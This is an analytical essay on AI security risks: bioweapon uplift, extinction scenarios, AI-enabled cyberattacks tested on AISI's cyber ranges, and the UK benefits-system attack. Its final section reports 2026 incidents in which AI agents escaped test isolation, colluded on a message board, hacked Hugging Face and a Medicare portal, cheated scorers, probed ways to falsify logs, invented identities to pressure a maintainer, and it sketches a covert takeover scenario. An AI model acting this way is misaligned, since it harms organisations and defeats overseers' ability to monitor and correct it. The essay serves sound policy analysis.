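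The Active Site trial is a better test, because its models had no classifiers and it ran from June to August 2025, almost exactly two years after the hearing. By then AI had not filled in all the missing pieces, at least for beginners, and it often supplied the wrong ones. A year later the models were clearly better, but Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 described significant help for well-resourced actors, who were already the most likely to succeed. The forecast of two years was therefore too early, and nobody has run the experiment that would show whether three years was right. Amodei was right that AI's biological knowledge would improve very quickly, and he has since repeated the warning in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

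His forecast is hard to score because "a substantial risk" of a capability could be a fair description even if the capability never arrives. He based the forecast on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which he described only in outline, offering senators a private briefing on the rest. Secrecy is sensible with this subject, but it meant the public had to take the most important evidence on trust.

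Amodei also warned that attackers might steal a model or adapt an open one, which could make a company's safeguards irrelevant. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by roughly four months to a year on general measures, so by late 2026 people with enough computing power could probably run a model as capable as those in the trial without a company monitoring its use. If that model's biological ability has kept pace with its general ability, safeguards on the newest commercial models can delay wider access to a given level of help but can't prevent it permanently.

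Governments therefore also need defences that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as checks on DNA orders and early detection of outbreaks. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from public funds and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a RAND exercise on how the US government might respond to AI that helps people make viruses, recommends better biological surveillance and early warning, as well as more intelligence work on who is acquiring dangerous capabilities.

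### Mass casualties and human extinction

Parliamentary speeches sometimes move from a terrorist using a virus to human extinction without considering less deadly outbreaks. An outbreak that killed one in 1,000 people worldwide would be a catastrophe, with about eight million deaths, but 99.9% of humanity would survive.

In 2025 a team at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill everyone, and its leader, Michael Vermeer, summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. It concluded that firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.

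A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only 8,000.

The team did not rule out extinction. It judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread them around the world. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if AI could arrange their production without anyone noticing.

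Vermeer argues that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to adopt that goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep going after society had collapsed. He considers such a system plausible but the task immensely difficult. The study covers only whether AI could succeed if it tried, so it gives no estimate of how likely this is.

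A small group using AI as a tool would find the last requirement the hardest. Its members would be as vulnerable as everyone else, and they would have to find and kill isolated survivors across the world without electricity, transport or suppliers. Evidence that AI helps amateurs in a laboratory is therefore relevant to the risk of a terrible attack but has very little bearing on the risk of extinction.

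Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies stopping AI development, because people care a lot about its benefits. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. Surveillance would help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, so governments can justify paying for it without knowing how much AI helps terrorists.

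## Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks could disable a country

No one is publicly known to have used AI to make a biological weapon, but criminals and at least one state have already used it to break into computers. How much damage they could do is still in dispute. Official warnings often use the word "cyberattack" both for a spy copying a ministry's files and for an enemy cutting off a country's water.

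### From stolen files to a national shutdown

The mildest kind of attack is an intrusion, where someone gets into a network and copies data. The intruder needs one weakness, such as a guessable password, and enough skill to reach the files before anyone notices. Hackers did this to the Foreign Office in October 2025. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, said there was a "low risk" that the attack had affected any individual, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025).

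To stop a service, an intruder has to reach the machines that run it and disable them before staff can isolate them. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production and hurt its suppliers so badly that official statisticians partly blamed it for a fall in UK economic output. The Co-op put its losses from another attack at £206 million. Computer Weekly mentions no role for AI in either attack, so attackers could evidently do this much harm without it.

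To disable several essential services for weeks, an attacker would have to successfully attack many organisations at about the same time. These organisations use different equipment, and sabotaging the equipment that controls pumps or turbines takes specialist knowledge. The attacker would also have to keep the services down while engineers restored backups or ran the machinery by hand.

Attackers can disrupt many organisations at once by hacking software they share. In late 2026 British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight because of hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). A similar hack on software that both power and water companies rely on would be far more dangerous.

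### What the AI Security Institute's early tests found

AISI measures hacking ability partly with a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The length of task AI can complete would grow a little under threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

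Leaving any single model out of the February estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the speed doesn't depend on one unusual model. Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

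The lengths are much less certain. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use the set to find the limit of the model's ability. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

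These tasks are separate puzzles, whereas a real attack links many steps. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts.

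The table shows these results alongside those from later, harder ranges. The last column gives the success rates reasonably compatible with each result, calculated by a standard method (the Wilson interval).

| Range | Model | Attempts completed | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
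| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's reliability well. The true success rate of Mythos Preview's first version could be as low as one in nine or higher than one in two. The increase from three successes to six could be due to chance rather than a doubling of ability. If both versions really succeeded about half the time, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

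The attempts show that the attack is possible, which is enough for some attackers. A criminal with an 11% chance against each of 20 similar networks would have about a 90% chance of breaking into at least one, if the outcomes were independent.

The Last Ones was also an easy target. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the staff and cause later attempts to fail.

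Cooling Tower is the test closest to an attack on infrastructure, because it includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the test's ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could sabotage machinery. The newer version succeeded three times, which is more worrying, but AISI describes both test networks as small and undefended.

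### A harder network

AISI's next test addressed some of these objections. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had three separate sections, tighter controls on administrators and software that automatically blocked attacks, and its builders deliberately left no route in.

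On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that both versions of Astra had broken into its hardened cyber range on every attempt that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 in computing.

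Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the test. The failed prediction is almost as informative as the result, because the people who built the test knew both the network and the models well and still expected it to remain unsolved for longer.

The test was easier than AISI intended, though. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without passwords. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and an important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The most important missing defence was a security team watching for intruders, because an attacker would struggle to go unnoticed by one for fifteen hours.

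Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks unaided. This seems fair, because Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

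Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, since AISI finds that these models trail the best ones by four to six months. Astra came out in September 2026, so the earliest they would catch up on that estimate is January 2027. Anyone who runs such a model can remove its safeguards, and AISI's test conditions would then be closer to those of a real attack.

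### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates both versions of Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy, and AISI's results support that rating, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A model reaches that level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. While still testing Astra, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.6 Sol was one level lower, at "High".

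The label describes what a model can do in tests, and neither way of qualifying for it requires the attack to shut anything down. Zero Energy fits the second way fairly well, since AISI gave the models a goal and no instructions. But the goal was to obtain one administrator's login credential, and an attacker would still have to do more to stop a service.

The security firm Irregular also tested Astra before its release and reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of "Critical". OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", since there is no agreed standard for how much protection that requires.

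On Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra found and exploited flaws every time, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If that holds in practice, the newest models are much better at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden, so an alert security team would still be a serious obstacle. AISI's test could not show this because it included no such team.

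### What attackers have done with AI

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used AI for most of the work of breaking in, but its purpose was to collect information. It is strong evidence that AI can help with theft at scale. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because spies usually want their victims' systems to keep working normally.

Criminals have since taken up AI agents too. Artex is a free tool that directs groups of agents to look for weaknesses in a network. Its developer intended it for security teams testing their own systems. The security company Check Point found ten criminal or suspect installations whose databases were open to the internet, so researchers could read the operators' instructions. In one campaign against cryptocurrency, the operators set 292 objectives, and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further prompting,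 according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

The agents in these cases found serious flaws and stole access to databases and cloud accounts. But the cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing, partly because agents sometimes mistook a routine reply from a computer for a successful theft. The attackers were probably not among the most skilled, since they left their own databases exposed. Check Point also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against this kind of threat.

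One operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 until the model's safeguards blocked the requests, then continued the attack with more permissive Chinese models.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions administers benefits and pensions for around 20 million people. On the night of 26 November 2026, it detected someone trying to get into its systems and took its online services down at about 9 p.m. People could not make new claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, or for Personal Independence Payment, which supports disabled people. Officials said the attack had moved no money and was not ransomware, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, according to Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*.

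Existing benefits and pensions were still paid. By 2 December DWP had restored the Universal Credit site, though it warned that access might be intermittent. It had found no evidence that the attackers took customer data. Some services were still down a week after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

On the public evidence, the department switched off the services itself. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio defended the decision in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. He said public-sector networks are huge and full of old systems, so when staff can't tell how far an intruder has got, "the only safe option is to pull the plug". An attacker may therefore be able to stop a service just by being detected in a part of the network where staff would respond by shutting the service down, which takes much less skill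 than sabotaging it.

Burnham's evidence to MPs that AI played a part in the attack was the "speed and nature of the activity", according to LBC. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary programs have been able to try huge numbers of passwords quickly for decades. The nature of the activity could be better evidence. For example, an intruder that read each error message and changed its approach within seconds, for hours on end, would look more like an AI agent than a person or a simple program. Burnham did not say whether investigators had seen anything like this.

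IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that the government had not named the tools or published a completed forensic finding. The government had also not established who was responsible. A foreign state or a criminal gang could have carried out the attack. It isn't certain that a person chose the target, since AI agents had broken into other organisations that year without anyone telling them to.

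Even if Burnham was right about the tools, AI may not have been essential. The NCSC said other recent attacks exploited old weaknesses and that AI gave the attackers no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### More reports in November than in six months

Burnham said the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave neither total, so the numbers could be small. If there were six reports from May to October, seven in November would make the statement true.

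The totals may well have been small. Days earlier, the NCSC had said it knew of "several" incidents since September involving autonomous hacking tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. But "AI-assisted" could be a much wider category and might include a fraudulent email written with a chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), Burnham said the reports came from both public and private organisations but gave no breakdown.

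The NCSC also assesses the reports it receives. In the year to August 2025, it received 1,727 tips about incidents. It judged that 429 needed its support and that 204 (about one in eight tips) were "nationally significant", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Burnham compared numbers of reports and did not say how many the NCSC had judged to need support or to be nationally significant.

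Victims also have to infer from the pattern of activity that an attacker used AI, as Burnham did with the DWP, because they rarely see the attacker's screen. They probably got better at this during November. The NCSC published a major report on cyber threats on the 3rd, and on the 24th it issued advice that included how to recognise attacks by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. That advice came too late to explain most of the month's reports, but weeks of publicity could have had an effect.

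Suppose there are 100 AI-assisted attacks every month, and victims recognise and report one in 100, making six reports in six months. If they then learned to recognise and report seven in 100, there would be seven reports in November alone, even though the number of attacks hadn't changed.

There was probably a real increase as well. Artex and several similar tools became freely available in 2026, and the security firm Infrawatch found such tools running on 8,105 machines. Some of those machines belong to people testing their own networks, so the figure isn't a count of attackers, but attackers who have a cheap new tool usually use it. The NCSC could clear up most of the uncertainty by publishing monthly totals and explaining how it decides that an attack is AI-assisted.

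### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

In its report of 3 November, the NCSC said it was "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessments normally use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80% to 90%. This forecast can be tested against events, unlike the NCSC's advice to be prepared.

However, a fairly small event could arguably fulfil the forecast, such as criminals using AI-written malware to lock the records of a single hospital trust. That would be a serious loss of one service, but nowhere near a national shutdown.

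The head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, gave a broader warning in a speech at the defence think tank RUSI. He said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The scale makes this warning more alarming, but the NCSC was less confident of it. There is still no prediction that services would stop, or for how long.

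Other officials have described the worst case. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, told the public to prepare for cyber incidents that could cut off water, sewage, phones and the internet. Yossi Karadi, who leads Israel's cyber-defence agency, warned a conference in Tel Aviv of attacks that could bring whole countries to a complete halt. Neither warning, as reported, included a probability. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was more definite about a smaller event. He said a major attack on Britain, similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, was "likely, if not inevitable", according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

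### The American warning about encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and related methods let computers verify who they are communicating with. Banks, power companies and governments use many of the same methods. If an attacker found an easy way to break one of them, a huge number of organisations could become vulnerable at once, and the attacker would no longer need to find a separate flaw in each.

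On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use. It called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, the agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption at once, and said any system its owner could not fix immediately should be isolated and monitored.

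The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Some coverage treated the two statements as a contradiction. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in IT Pro's *Confused by warnings?* that they address different questions. An enemy can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later when better methods arrive. Information that must stay secret for 20 years is therefore already at risk, even though nobody can break the encryption today.

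His explanation makes sense, but it limits what the warning shows about a national shutdown, because reading old messages is espionage. It would not turn off a power station, although stolen secrets might help someone plan an attack that could.

The discoveries remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how serious they are. They are also easy to confuse with a theoretical result that Anthropic had published two days earlier about the newer encryption that organisations are supposed to adopt, but an American official said the NSA's warning was about something else. The advice to upgrade is sound either way, since the NSA had been giving it for years because of quantum computers.

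### Whether defenders gain as much

An AI model that helps an attacker find a flaw in a system can also help the system's owner find it. The owner has some advantages because they can examine the system openly, use the best commercial models legally and repair the flaw before anyone exploits it. In two British pilot schemes, officials used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to Woollacott. Anthropic began a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software when it announced Mythos Preview.

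Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe, as Epoch AI reports. This is useful evidence against the idea that a powerful model will cause a catastrophe as soon as it is released. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and attackers may take months to learn how to use a new tool.

Finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone then fixes it. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to exploit a flaw after its repair became public, and a hospital installed the repair in 15 days, five days before attackers could use the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to five, the hospital is exposed for four days even though it installs the repair three times as fast. This is why Haigh wants organisations to install urgent repairs within hours.

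Many defenders can't install a repair immediately. A hospital may have to test it first, because a faulty repair could stop its machines just as an attack would. Attackers have less need for such caution, since they lose very little if they break something by accident. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up, according to IT Pro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

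The government plans a national system of defensive AI agents called Cyber Shield. It will probably begin by finding threats, since stopping them automatically is a much more distant goal. Some experts quoted by CPO Magazine doubt that automatically stopping threats is feasible at all.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, after a "painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI well. He also fears that AI will reveal more weaknesses than organisations have the staff to fix, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. Both could happen, because a large bank might become much safer while a small water company becomes an easier target. Average security across organisations would therefore be a poor guide to whether the water supply is at risk.

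The most encouraging evidence is that attackers mostly exploit simple faults. The NCSC found that AI tools were getting in through default passwords, leaked logins and badly configured systems. Organisations have known how to fix these faults for years, but many have left them in place because attackers used to be too busy to find them.

### Attacking many services at once

AI would probably contribute most to a national shutdown by supplying labour. A hacking team can give its full attention to only a few targets at a time, but it can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. At the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed in AISI's test, attacks on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000. The true cost would be higher because real networks vary a great deal and some have good defenders, but even ten times that figure would be trivial for a government.

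Most of those attacks would only get the attacker inside. Shutting down a power grid or a water system would require further work on industrial equipment, timed so that the first failures did not warn the remaining targets. The attacker would then have to keep the systems down despite repairs. Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover were without key systems for weeks in 2025, according to The Independent's *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*, so long outages at single companies are realistic. But nobody has yet caused outages that long across several essential services in one country.

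The groups most able to try also have reasons not to. Criminals want a ransom, which is hard to collect from a country whose banks have stopped working. Hostile states were behind 75% of attacks on British infrastructure, according to Horne, and they have the skill and patience to prepare for years. But a state that shut down another country's hospitals and power would risk a military response, so it would be most likely to do so during a war. (Disabling a nuclear power's weapons by hacking would be a much harder task.)

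Israel's experience is a partial test of whether cyberattacks could disable a country. During its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Iranian hackers ran 1,200 operations that each tried to deceive thousands of Israelis, according to Karadi. Israel handled more than 26,000 serious incidents that year. The Jerusalem Post understood that defenders stopped about two-thirds of them before they did any damage, and that the rest mostly affected data. It reasoned that a major attack on infrastructure would probably have become public. Iran had a strong motive but apparently failed to shut down Israel's essential services. However, Israel is unusually well defended, and the war predated all the models that completed AISI's ranges.

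A country can also reduce the damage without knowing how good its attackers are. Horne has told every organisation to plan for working without its computers and for rebuilding them quickly. A hospital that can run on paper for a fortnight is much harder to shut down, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Britain does not seem well prepared. Ten days before the DWP attack, a House of Lords committee called the government's resilience plans outdated, according to IT Pro's *DWP cyber attack*.

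## When the AI system itself is the threat

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations although nobody had asked them to. Some parliamentarians see these incidents as early signs of a danger with no hostile state, terrorist or criminal behind it. Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, wrote in PoliticsHome that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could own and use, and would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

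### An adversary that nobody commands

Sobel's argument has three premises:

1. A superintelligent system would have aims that people did not choose.
2. It could act on those aims in the world.
3. People could not stop it.

An ordinary mistake in training could make the first premise true. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, and the model may learn to get those results in a way they didn't want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

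The argument also depends on those aims being dangerous. People who accept it usually say that even a system with a trivial aim and no hatred of anyone could come into conflict with the people around it, because money, computing power, access to other systems and staying switched on help with almost any aim. This is plausible for a system that plans months ahead, but less so for one that works on a single task for a few hours and then stops.

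Sobel treats the third premise as certain, writing that if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". He may be right, but nobody has built such a system, and he relies mainly on warnings from scientists and company heads. He quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientific officer, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. That would be good advice even if the chance of losing control were fairly small, so it doesn't support Sobel's certainty.

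Sobel's kill-switch amendment would create a power to shut down dangerous AI. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of a similar American bill said that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention". But a kill switch is useful only if people can still stop the system. Sobel accepts that the switch has limits, so he also wants a ban.

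### Why this weakens the case for racing

If Sobel is right, the winner of the race for superintelligence will have the first uncontrollable system running in its own data centres and connected to its own networks. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, illustrates this risk on a small scale. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems before reaching Hugging Face, then gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters.

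Supporters of racing can reply that a careful country should still build advanced AI before a reckless one does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either country would have a 10% chance of losing control of its AI if it took its time, but hurrying would raise this to 30% for the careful country and 40% for the reckless one. If both race and are equally likely to win, the chance of losing control is 35%. If both slow down, it is 10%. If only the careful country stops, it is 40%, unless the reckless one slows down once it has no competitor.

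The argument is therefore a strong reason for an international agreement but a much weaker reason for one country to stop alone. Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seek a worldwide ban. The British ban would change little by itself, because the leading models are American.

A government could also accept Sobel's argument but keep racing to build systems just short of superintelligence, expecting to control them. Nobody knows where superintelligence begins, so the government might cross that threshold by accident.

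### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another anyway, using an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

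The agents were trying to get better scores. Many could not solve their tasks in the way their instructions required, so they looked for information about the scoring software. According to OpenAI, most had already obtained the right answers by cheating but believed the software would check their methods. It did not, so they had no need to attack another company.

A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. But of the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

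AISI had its own incident later that month, while testing models on a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

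Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and those nine were about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

Anthropic also said its models had hacked real organisations during safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models had hacked three organisations and that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly.

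SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 5 September that it had not told the public about another case, in which AI agents took over a disused German wiki. The admission came after outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site.

### How far the government's reassurance holds

Two days later, Narayan assured Parliament that standard controls would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, which had all occurred in testing or development, some with reduced safeguards.

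The investigations mostly support him. OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack, this time with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, said that an agent may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI had allowed its agents onto the open internet and had no live monitoring designed for the test.

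"Almost certainly" is still a strong phrase. OpenAI had checked its isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. It had also improved its monitors with hindsight, so the later result may overstate how well they work. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the problem in July did not understand how serious it was, so better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

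The Medicare case became public 17 days after Narayan's statement. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The break-in may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

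OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The email came three days after Narayan's statement, so he probably knew nothing about the breach when he spoke.

| | Hugging Face | AISI's test | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hacking | Hacking | Research on medical spending |
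| Setting | Internal test | Government test | Internal test |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Some switched off | Usual ones missing |
| Internet access | Not intended | Allowed | Needed for the task |
| Time before the operator noticed | About 8 days | About 3 days | Up to 8 weeks |
| Source | OpenAI | AISI | Information Age |

Narayan's description of the setting fits the Medicare case. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said the agent was taking part in "an internal evaluation". The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

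But the task makes the case more worrying, because a customer might easily ask about medical spending, whereas a hacking test invites hacking. A laboratory can also run a hacking test offline, but an agent needs the internet to do online research. The developer has to limit what the agent does there and watch it closely, but OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks.

The Australian government had not noticed either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The portal was old, and Narayan's judgement would suggest that ordinary security measures might well have kept the agent out. By that October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations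 worldwide about incidents involving its agents, while Narayan's assurance in September had covered only the few that were public.

Narayan pointed to this case in October when he predicted a breach of Britain's own defences, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The Australian government considers its direct effects minor. If Narayan meant a breach of that size, his forecast is easy to believe and less alarming than it sounds.

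### What the agents wanted

The incidents are strong evidence for part of Sobel's argument. Agents did serious things that nobody had asked for, sometimes by the hundred, and affected real organisations. But the published investigations found no agent that was trying to harm people or take power, only agents trying to pass a test or find a statistic.

Some behaviour at OpenAI went beyond ordinary cheating, though. Agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some collected passwords and access in case the group could use them. This was a kind of power-seeking, but only to fool a scorer. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training its agents to work together.

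The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small tests of one method. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring software, not people, but people rely on the same records. At AISI, an agent tried to deceive a real person, although the institute can't say whether or when the agent understood that the person was real.

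The evidence that people could not stop such systems is much weaker. AISI shut its test down within about an hour of discovering what was happening, and none of the investigations describes an agent that defeated an attempt to switch it off. The people in charge were slow to notice, however, and this separate problem may get worse. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

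Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The lack of evidence for more harmful aims is therefore partly due to a lack of testing.

### Waiting for proof

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the world may not get a clearer warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expected that the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

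Such a group might recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to find it. As the company handed more work to AI, the group could gain control of how the company developed future systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems too. Cotra pointed out that the July agents had made little effort to hide from people and could easily have tried harder.

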